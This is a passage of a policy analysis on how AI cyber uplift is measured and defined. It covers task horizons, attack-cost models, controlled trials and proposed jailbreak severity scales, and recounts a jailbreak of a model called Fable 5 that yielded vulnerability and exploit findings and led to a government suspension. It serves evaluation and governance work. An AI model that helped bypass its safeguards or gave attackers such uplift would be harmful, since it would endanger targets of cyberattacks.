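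Judgement also lets a developer act before it has proof. Suppose safeguards would cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth buying once the chance of danger exceeds 5%, even if no one can yet demonstrate the danger. This makes "cannot rule out" a useful standard. OpenAI applied it to its Astra model in August 2026, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the conclusion the day after the company reached it. OpenAI also plans and evaluates as though each new model could reach High.

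However, the same discretion lets a developer delay safeguards. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) collects the main criticisms of company frameworks. One is that loosely defined capability levels invite different interpretations and may therefore fail to trigger safeguards. If a company decides that its model's help to attackers is not yet "meaningful", an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

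This affects enforcement. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The study also finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. But ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on their protocols for deciding whether to proceed with a model, far above any company's score for defining how much risk it would accept.

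Defining a threshold in words does not make it last either. OpenAI's framework defined its cyber levels in words, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it only 16 months after its last update. Google DeepMind made its framework less precise, the opposite of what its critics wanted. The SaferAI study records that the company merged two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks into one less precise definition. Google may have learned that the numbers were badly chosen, or it may have wanted more freedom, but it did not publish a justification, so outsiders cannot easily tell.

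Schuett and colleagues also want limits on developers' discretion. They assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles. They expect the approach to become more rule-based over time. The oversight they call for is still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds few external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

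A company can accept some constraints without giving up judgement. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must first confirm that this would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. A regulator could check for this acknowledgement and compare the two companies' safeguards, but would still have to rely largely on OpenAI's interpretation of "meaningfully".

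## The case for replacing adjectives with numbers

A regulator who doubts how OpenAI applies "meaningfully" has no agreed figure to check it against. If the company had promised that relaxing a safeguard would raise a novice's chance of success by at most 2 percentage points, the regulator could commission a trial that might show the promise was false. Scores on the same test can also show how much one model improves on another when both are rated "High", a label that can cover very different levels of capability.

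Researchers have tried to quantify AI's help to attackers by measuring how long a task a model can complete, how much cheaper it could make an attack, how much extra damage it might cause in a year, or how much better people do with it in a controlled trial.

### The length of task a model can complete

AISI's narrow cyber suite is a collection of self-contained hacking exercises. In each one, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI assigns each exercise the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the whole suite and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

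AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

The choice of 80% has a large effect on the result. METR, which developed the general method, fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

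success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 80%, (t / h)^b is a quarter. If b is 1, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes goes with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. If b is 0.5, the 50% horizon is over four hours. A headline that gives a horizon without the success rate is therefore almost useless for comparison.

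In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision is consistent with AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which had described 8 months as an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time. At the slower rate, horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year, and a 16-minute horizon would take 39 months to reach eight hours. At the faster rate, they grow 5.9-fold in a year, and the same increase would take 23 months. AISI does not offer either trend as a forecast.

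The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's tests on software tasks. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Part of the difficulty is that the suite is running out of hard tasks. A tester can't find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80% unless the model sometimes fails. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

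A task horizon specifies the task and expresses the model's ability in a clear unit, but it does not specify an attacker. It also lacks the baseline used for uplift, which is how well an attacker would do without the model. The expert's time measures only how hard the exercise is. The 80% is a success rate on exercises and is unrelated to the 80–90% probability that British analysts mean by "highly likely".

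AISI also grades its exercises by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the grades for a set of 70 exercises that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

| Grade | Typical experience needed | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
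| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

These grades are easier to understand than a horizon, and they resemble the skill levels in Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds. But they describe the difficulty of the exercise, not the skill of the person using the model. A model that solves apprentice-level exercises by itself may help a novice greatly but do little for an apprentice, who could already solve many of them.

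The definitions of the grades have also changed. The December 2025 report described apprentice level as less than one year of experience, and found that models could complete tasks at that level half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The later definition is one to three years. AISI may only have described the same exercises differently, but someone comparing "apprentice-level" results from the two publications would need to know whether the exercises also changed.

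Grades and horizons can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level exercises and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the six longest exercises, Mythos Preview did slightly better. Both gaps are small, and AISI later received a stronger version of Mythos Preview, so I would not put much weight on either ranking.

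### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. They start from real attacks and look for those stages, to avoid measuring a model's rapid progress on tasks that never held attackers back.

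Capability uplift gives more people the skill to launch sophisticated attacks, as when a novice becomes able to write a working exploit. Throughput uplift increases the speed and scale of attacks, as when a criminal group that always wrote good phishing emails starts sending ten times as many. Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds mostly concern capability, while OpenAI's phrase about bottlenecks to scaling is largely about throughput.

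The method resembles how statisticians measure inflation, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Here the basket contains seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, which the researchers chose after analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyber attacks. They divide each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance through "weaponisation" (preparing the malicious code) to the final theft or damage.

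To find out which stages of an attack cost most, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Each expert took two of the attacks and estimated the days of work and other spending each stage would take if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called any stage that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

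Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Installing the malware on the victim's system accounted for only about 3%.

These shares put a limit on how much AI can save. If stage i makes up a share wᵢ of the cost and AI reduces the cost of that stage by a fraction rᵢ, the total saving is

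w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇r₇.

If AI halved the cost of weaponisation and changed nothing else, an average attack would become 18% cheaper. A tenfold reduction would save 32%, and even eliminating the cost entirely would save only 36%. A large reduction in the cost of one stage can therefore make the whole attack only modestly cheaper, unless AI reduces the cost of the other stages too.

The dollar figures are much less stable than the shares. The final stage cost $525,000 on average across the 13 cases, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

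The researchers then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished exercises aimed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection and hiding who was responsible (40%) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now far behind the best models, so the method will stay useful longer than the score.

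The researchers wanted the method to end with a "cost differential score" for each model, but they report solve rates and a chart of potential savings by stage instead. A solve rate does not determine the saving. A model with a 40% solve rate could save an attacker close to 100% of the cost if the attacker can cheaply rerun it until it succeeds, but it may save nothing if each failure alerts the victim.

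The method has one of the clearest baselines in the field, a median Google expert without AI tools. That baseline suits questions about throughput better than questions about novices. A stage that takes a Google expert two days may be impossible for a beginner, and if AI makes it possible, a percentage saving can't express that gain.

### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to go all the way from a test score to dollars. Many of them work at SaferAI, the organisation whose researchers scored developers' frameworks. They build a separate risk model for each of nine kinds of attack, in six steps:

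1. They choose a scenario by combining an attacker, a target and a method. They grade attackers from OC1, a hobbyist, to OC5, the most capable states on a top-priority operation.
2. They split the yearly harm into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They then split the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
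3. They estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help, using published data and case studies. An expert reviews the result.
4. They choose a benchmark for each factor. One is Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that several developers cite. The other is BountyBench, 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. They rank the tasks by difficulty and describe a model by the hardest one it can solve.
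5. They ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task. Experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two.
6. They run a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Many such draws produce a range of possible yearly harm.

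The first three steps cover the actor, task, target and baseline, and the last three produce an amount with its uncertainty. Of the four methods, only this one is designed to produce a complete uplift claim, including the damage.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack makes the result very sensitive to each estimate. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success if the previous one worked. The whole attack succeeds 8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 17% of the time. An expert who was wrong by 10 points on every step would therefore misjudge the attack's overall chance of success by a factor of about two.

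Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by an OC3 group. The group breaks in through an application exposed to the internet, steals the company's data and encrypts its systems. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so for a full set of answers, each expert would have had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

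Because this takes weeks or months, the researchers also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the estimates as five different security experts. For the chances of success, its answers were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower.

The gap in total harm was much larger. Human experts' estimates of the increase over the baseline could be more than ten times those of the AI estimators. Differences in the individual quantities can easily multiply into a gap of that size. If the AI estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, their product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of the human figure.

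The human estimates were also heavily skewed. A few very bad outcomes pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A minister who saw only the average would probably mistake it for the typical result.

For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came entirely from AI estimators, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies.

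Murray and colleagues think these reductions come partly from the way the AI estimators express uncertainty. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of $1 million of damage, but a small chance of enormous losses brings the average to $3 million. An estimator might raise the best guess to $1.2 million to reflect the added risk from AI, but give only a narrow range around it. The average would then fall by 60% even though the best guess rose by 20%.

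The estimates can also depend more on the estimators' prior assumptions than on benchmark scores. Phishing by hobbyists had the largest increase of any scenario at the October 2025 level, which the AI estimators attributed to AI's skill at writing personalised emails and researching victims. Neither benchmark tests deception, so the benchmark score contributed little to this estimate.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their other reservations include these:

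- Attackers and victims publish little about failed attacks, so the baseline data are thin.
- The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, with no effective safeguards.
- They do not include new defences that companies might adopt in response, some of which would use AI.
- Each step either succeeds or fails, although a real intruder may half succeed and leave traces that help defenders later.
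- The nine scenarios don't add up to the total cyber risk.

Murray and colleagues also define three kinds of uplift. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and "volume uplift" is the same ratio for the number of attempts. They give no formula for "target uplift", the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. These labels do not match Google DeepMind's, although both groups prefer numbers to adjectives. If AI draws new people into sophisticated attacks, Rodriguez and colleagues count that as capability uplift, while Murray and colleagues count it as volume uplift.

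### Trials of people with and without AI

The most direct measure of uplift is a controlled trial, and AISI commissioned one from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, some in cybersecurity.

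The challenges formed three complete attack chains. The researchers generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing a whole chain at any skill level. On the easiest chain, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences in speed were not significant either.

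A result that is not statistically significant does not show that AI made no difference. Suppose that 8 of 40 novices finish without AI and 15 of 40 finish with it. The gap is 17.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +37 points, which is compatible with both no uplift and a very large one. A trial would need several times as many people to tell the two apart.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the measured uplift was close to zero and the trial could not show whether AI had brought people much closer to success. The researchers found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

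Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with safeguards, and an attacker who knew how to remove the safeguards might have got more help.

A few months later, the same team gave the challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer by themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. People in the trial had been given up to eight hours and an AI chatbot.

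On the hardest chains, the estimated uplift for novices thus went from about zero to potentially almost 100 percentage points in well under a year. Both the models and the tools had changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers also ran the tool themselves instead of recruiting novices, so this was not a second trial. But RAND published the first result in May 2026, and by that summer it was already badly out of date as evidence that AI barely helps novices.

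Evidence about who gains most is also mixed. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Among the 120 teams that used AI agents, compared with 958 human-only teams, experienced teams gained more than less-skilled ones. Results from RAND's trial tentatively suggested the opposite. I would trust the trial's design more, because Hack The Box did not assign AI at random and the teams that used it may have differed in other ways, but neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

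Trials also can't cover every attacker. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which a leading state's hackers attack espionage targets. A trial can't measure the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet either, which is why they prefer estimates tied to benchmark scores.

### How the four methods compare

The methods specify different elements of an uplift claim.

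| Element | Task horizon | Attack-chain analysis | Risk model | Controlled trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | None (the model works alone) | Median-skilled Google expert | One of five grades, from hobbyist to leading state | Recruited novices and technical people |
| Task | Self-contained exercises | Each stage of a known attack | A whole attack | Three attack chains |
| Target | Undefended practice systems | Past victims for costs, practice systems for tests | A type of organisation | Undefended practice systems |
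| Baseline | None | The same expert without AI | Attackers with negligible help from AI | Control group without AI |
| Amount of help | Hours of expert work completed | Fall in cost | Change in expected yearly damage | Difference in completion rates, or ratio of speeds |
| How sure | Error range on the horizon | Experts' confidence in each cost | Range of simulated outcomes | Statistical significance |

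No formula converts one of these amounts into another. If a model's time horizon doubles, the cost of an attack might halve, or it might not change because the expensive stage requires something the exercises leave out.

### Tests without defenders

Real companies monitor their networks and can remove intruders. Neither AISI's exercises nor the simulated networks it uses to test longer attacks have defenders who do this, so a model that sets off many alarms can score as well as one that sets off none.

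This bias overstates the danger, but the token cap and AISI's simple tools make models look weaker than they are. The published horizon is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a model could do against a real company.

AISI has concluded that test environments without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues recommend the same change but warn that such tests cost more and depend on the skill of the defenders. Two testers with different defenders could get different numbers for the same model.

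### Different tools, different numbers

Several testers have estimated cyber task horizons with METR's method, using their own tasks and tools, and they already disagree. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an independent estimate from June 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a later one by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm.

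| Estimate | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes (best models) | About 5 months |
| AISI, for mid-2025 | 50% | Over an hour (best models) | About 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 |

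At the same success rate, AISI's horizon for the best models of mid-2025 was at least ten times Peters's. Peters allowed only one attempt per task, which may explain some of the gap. The tasks also differed.

The doubling times agree better than the horizons, as we would expect if one tester's tools lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor, k. The horizon at time x then becomes k × h₀ × 2^(x/d), where h₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time, so d doesn't change. This no longer holds if better tools help new models more than old ones. AISI has found that newer models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so the trend it measured with a capped budget may understate how fast they are improving.

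This is a serious problem for anyone writing a threshold, because a threshold has to set a specific level. A developer could pass or fail a threshold of "an 80% horizon of four hours" by choosing a different token budget, even though it sounds much more exact than "meaningful uplift". The threshold would have to name the test suite, the tools and the token budget as well as the number.

### Tests that become too easy

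Scores stop being informative once models solve every task, which can happen quickly. RAND's harder challenges went from nearly impossible for its participants to easy for an agent within months. Murray and colleagues treated a model that could solve the hardest Cybench and BountyBench tasks as a future case, but by 2026 Mythos had solved all of Cybench.

Testers can add harder tasks, and AISI is doing so. However, scores on a new suite cannot be compared with older models' scores unless the testers also run those models on it.

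### Guesses inside the calculation

Perhaps the most damaging objection is that the numbers depend on the same judgement as the adjectives. Experts guessed how long most of AISI's exercises would take a human. One or two Google employees guessed what it would cost to repeat each of the 13 major attacks. In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark, however hard the task was. A simulation that multiplies such answers together still produces a result that looks precise.

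Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see where they disagree. I think their results support this. Human and AI estimators nearly agreed about how often each step of a ransomware attack would succeed, but disagreed about how many attackers there would be, how often they would try and how much damage they would do. If both groups had called the uplift "significant", nobody would have known what they disagreed about. Better data on criminals could narrow the disagreement, but another hacking benchmark probably would not.

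The reply does not justify putting the final dollar figure into a release policy, and Murray and colleagues do not claim it does. The case for numbers is strongest when one tester repeats a measurement over time or when a trial reports a difference with its uncertainty, and weaker when a reader compares figures from different testers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise benchmarks for uplift in offensive operations, and that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide.

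## The case for a common scale, and the attempts so far

Even precise measurements of uplift are not comparable unless researchers measure the same thing. Suppose two companies measure uplift with perfect accuracy. One finds that its model raises novices' chance of success by 12 percentage points over the tools of 2021. The other finds that its model raises computer science graduates' chance of success by 3 points over today's tools. Nobody could tell from these figures which model helps attackers more.

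Supporters of a common scale want developers and governments to agree on definitions now, while measurement is still poor. Anthropic made this case in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) for the narrower problem of jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It accepted that any scoring method would be imperfect, but saw value in communicating roughly how severe a finding is.

Shared definitions would also let researchers combine weak evidence. In the earlier example of a trial with 40 novices in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from about −2 to +37 points. If three developers ran that trial with the same kind of participants, task, target and baseline, they could pool their data. If each got the same result, the pooled interval would narrow to about +6 to +29 points, which excludes zero. Pooling would make little sense if each developer defined "novice"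 differently.

A company that had committed to a shared definition would also find it harder to change what "significant" means after seeing its test results. It could still choose when to act. One company could restrict a model at a 5-point gain and another at 10, and outsiders could see which was stricter.

Legislators, companies and the US government have each tried to settle some of the terms.

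| Attempt | What it defines for everyone | What each party still decides | Who has taken it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Cyber offence as a type of risk | Its own risk tiers | Companies that signed, including five of the six in the Forum's comparison (Meta declined) |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | The size of a catastrophe | Its own capability thresholds | Binding on large developers |
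| Frontier Model Forum's cyber workstream | Two broad dangers | The meaning of "significant" and "hardened" | The Forum's members, in general terms |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (draft, July 2026) | Four criteria and five levels | When and how to respond | Anthropic, for its own responses |
| US executive order (June 2026) | One classified test and threshold | Whether to give the government early access | Large developers that agreed to a voluntary framework in August |

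### Laws that name the risk but not the level

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems. A model can create this risk by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers or by significantly increasing their potential impact.

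This covers help to both novices and experts, but it describes the amount of help only as "significant" and gives no baseline. Each signatory then writes its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The code does not fix where any tier begins, so another signatory could start its second tier much higher or lower than OpenAI does in its Tiers 1 to 3.

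California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The part on cyberattacks covers those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that guided a novice through an attack causing $2 billion of property damage would provide a great deal of uplift. The attack would probably fall outside that part of the definition, because the novice would be directing it, but the EU's description would include it.

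California's law gives a figure for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood. One developer might think a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion attack is material, while another might require a 1-in-20 chance. The first would act at an expected loss of $1 million and the second at $50 million. The law requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use but lets them choose those thresholds.

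A federal law of the kind Anthropic proposes would leave the same gap. In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, although its summary replaces California's figures with "significant death, injury, or damage". The proposals would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, but they give no equivalent figure for offensive cyber capability.

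Under Anthropic's plan, an independent evaluator would have to publish whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment of each risk. But without shared definitions, readers might not learn whether a disagreement was about the model or about the meaning of "significant".

### The Forum's call for consensus

Members of the Frontier Model Forum could agree on definitions without waiting for a law. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes a programme that includes this among its aims and is meant to develop common approaches to capability and risk thresholds.

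In its February 2026 comparison, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that consensus on "significant" uplift "may be useful" and that consensus on "state of the art" security "may be necessary". The security term is probably easier to define, because engineers can list controls, such as how quickly an organisation installs fixes, and check whether a network has them. However, none of the six companies' thresholds in the comparison contains that phrase, so members would also have to connect the definition to the terms they do use, such as "hardened" and "reasonably hardened".

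The Forum came close to defining uplift in the same document. It wrote that models are thought to cross a critical threshold when their help "meaningfully reduces" the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need. This is useful because researchers can measure years of training, dollars and hours. But it is unclear whether a 20% reduction in time is meaningful, and a model might reduce one of the three while increasing another, such as by halving the time an attack takes but requiring more expertise to operate.

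As of late August 2026, the February comparison was the only publication the Forum listed for the workstream. Members may have agreed on more in private, since the Forum reviews its cyber material to avoid publishing anything that would help attackers. But a private definition would not help a regulator or an insurer interpret a company's announcement.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, and they had no common terms for settling it. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

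On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, whether inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

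Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers almost nothing new. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the uplift was close to zero, because attackers could have got the same help elsewhere.

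The government published much less about its reasoning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes the administration as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and Commerce acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

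The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic asked what this jailbreak had added to the tools already available. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone had bypassed such a capable model's safeguards within days of its release, regardless of what the model produced.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But Axios reported that it was unclear which changes had resolved the department's concerns (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

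Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that description fits both, it can't explain why Commerce suspended the model with the old safeguards and approved it with the new ones. Other developers therefore learned very little about how severe a jailbreak has to be before the government acts.

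### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing a common scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version in July so that developers and governments could begin to discuss jailbreaks "in consistent terms". The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4).

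Each level is supposed to be "several times" more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, a Critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a Low one, and if it means five, 125 times.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which it works.
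- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is.

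Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, it would get a higher rating because the attacker would have gained something new. A jailbreak used to find Log4Shell today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The ratings differ because the baseline has changed, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

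By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. An official who disagreed would know to look for a harmful task on which the jailbroken Fable 5 did better than anything already available. The two sides had no such test in June.

The moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak, since a fix achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another model. It is less suitable for tracking total danger, because it allows the risk creep that the Forum described for developers' thresholds. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated less severe, even though attackers would have two ways to get the same help.

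The draft also gives more weight to experts than most developers' thresholds do. Under capability gain, an assessor asks whether the jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices". A jailbreak that sped up a few experts might therefore score higher than one that let thousands of novices carry out attacks that experts find routine, even if the novices did more total damage.

Resilient Cyber's commentary *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The two systems use the same names for their five bands. "Critical" now has a different definition depending on whether it describes a software flaw, a jailbreak or an OpenAI model.

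CNAS proposed its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What does the jailbreak unlock? | Capability gain | "Unlocks" |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth, within cyber attacks | Universality, within one subject or across several |
| How easily can others get it and use it? | Discoverability and ease of weaponisation, scored separately | "Diffusion" |
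| Does it work throughout a long task? | No separate score | "Depth", from one exchange to long-running AI agents |
| Who makes the assessment? | No outside body named | CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) |

The two proposals agree on most important points but could still rank jailbreaks differently. Only CNAS directly scores whether a jailbreak keeps working after a single exchange, and one that doesn't is much less useful for a long attack. CNAS also wants the government to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. In June, such testing would have given officials their own evidence on whether other models could do what Fable 5 did, instead of leaving them to rely on Anthropic's.

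Neither scale rates models. Even if every developer adopted Anthropic's, a reader would still be unable to compare Microsoft's "High" with OpenAI's.

### A classified threshold in the United States

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had ordered officials to create a common threshold for models themselves. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* instructs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

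Of all the attempts, the NSA's labeling comes closest to a common level, because the agency applies the same test and threshold to every model. But the public cannot see the test or the threshold, and officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Developers cannot refuse the label, although they can refuse to hand over the model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the NSA labels a model using a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

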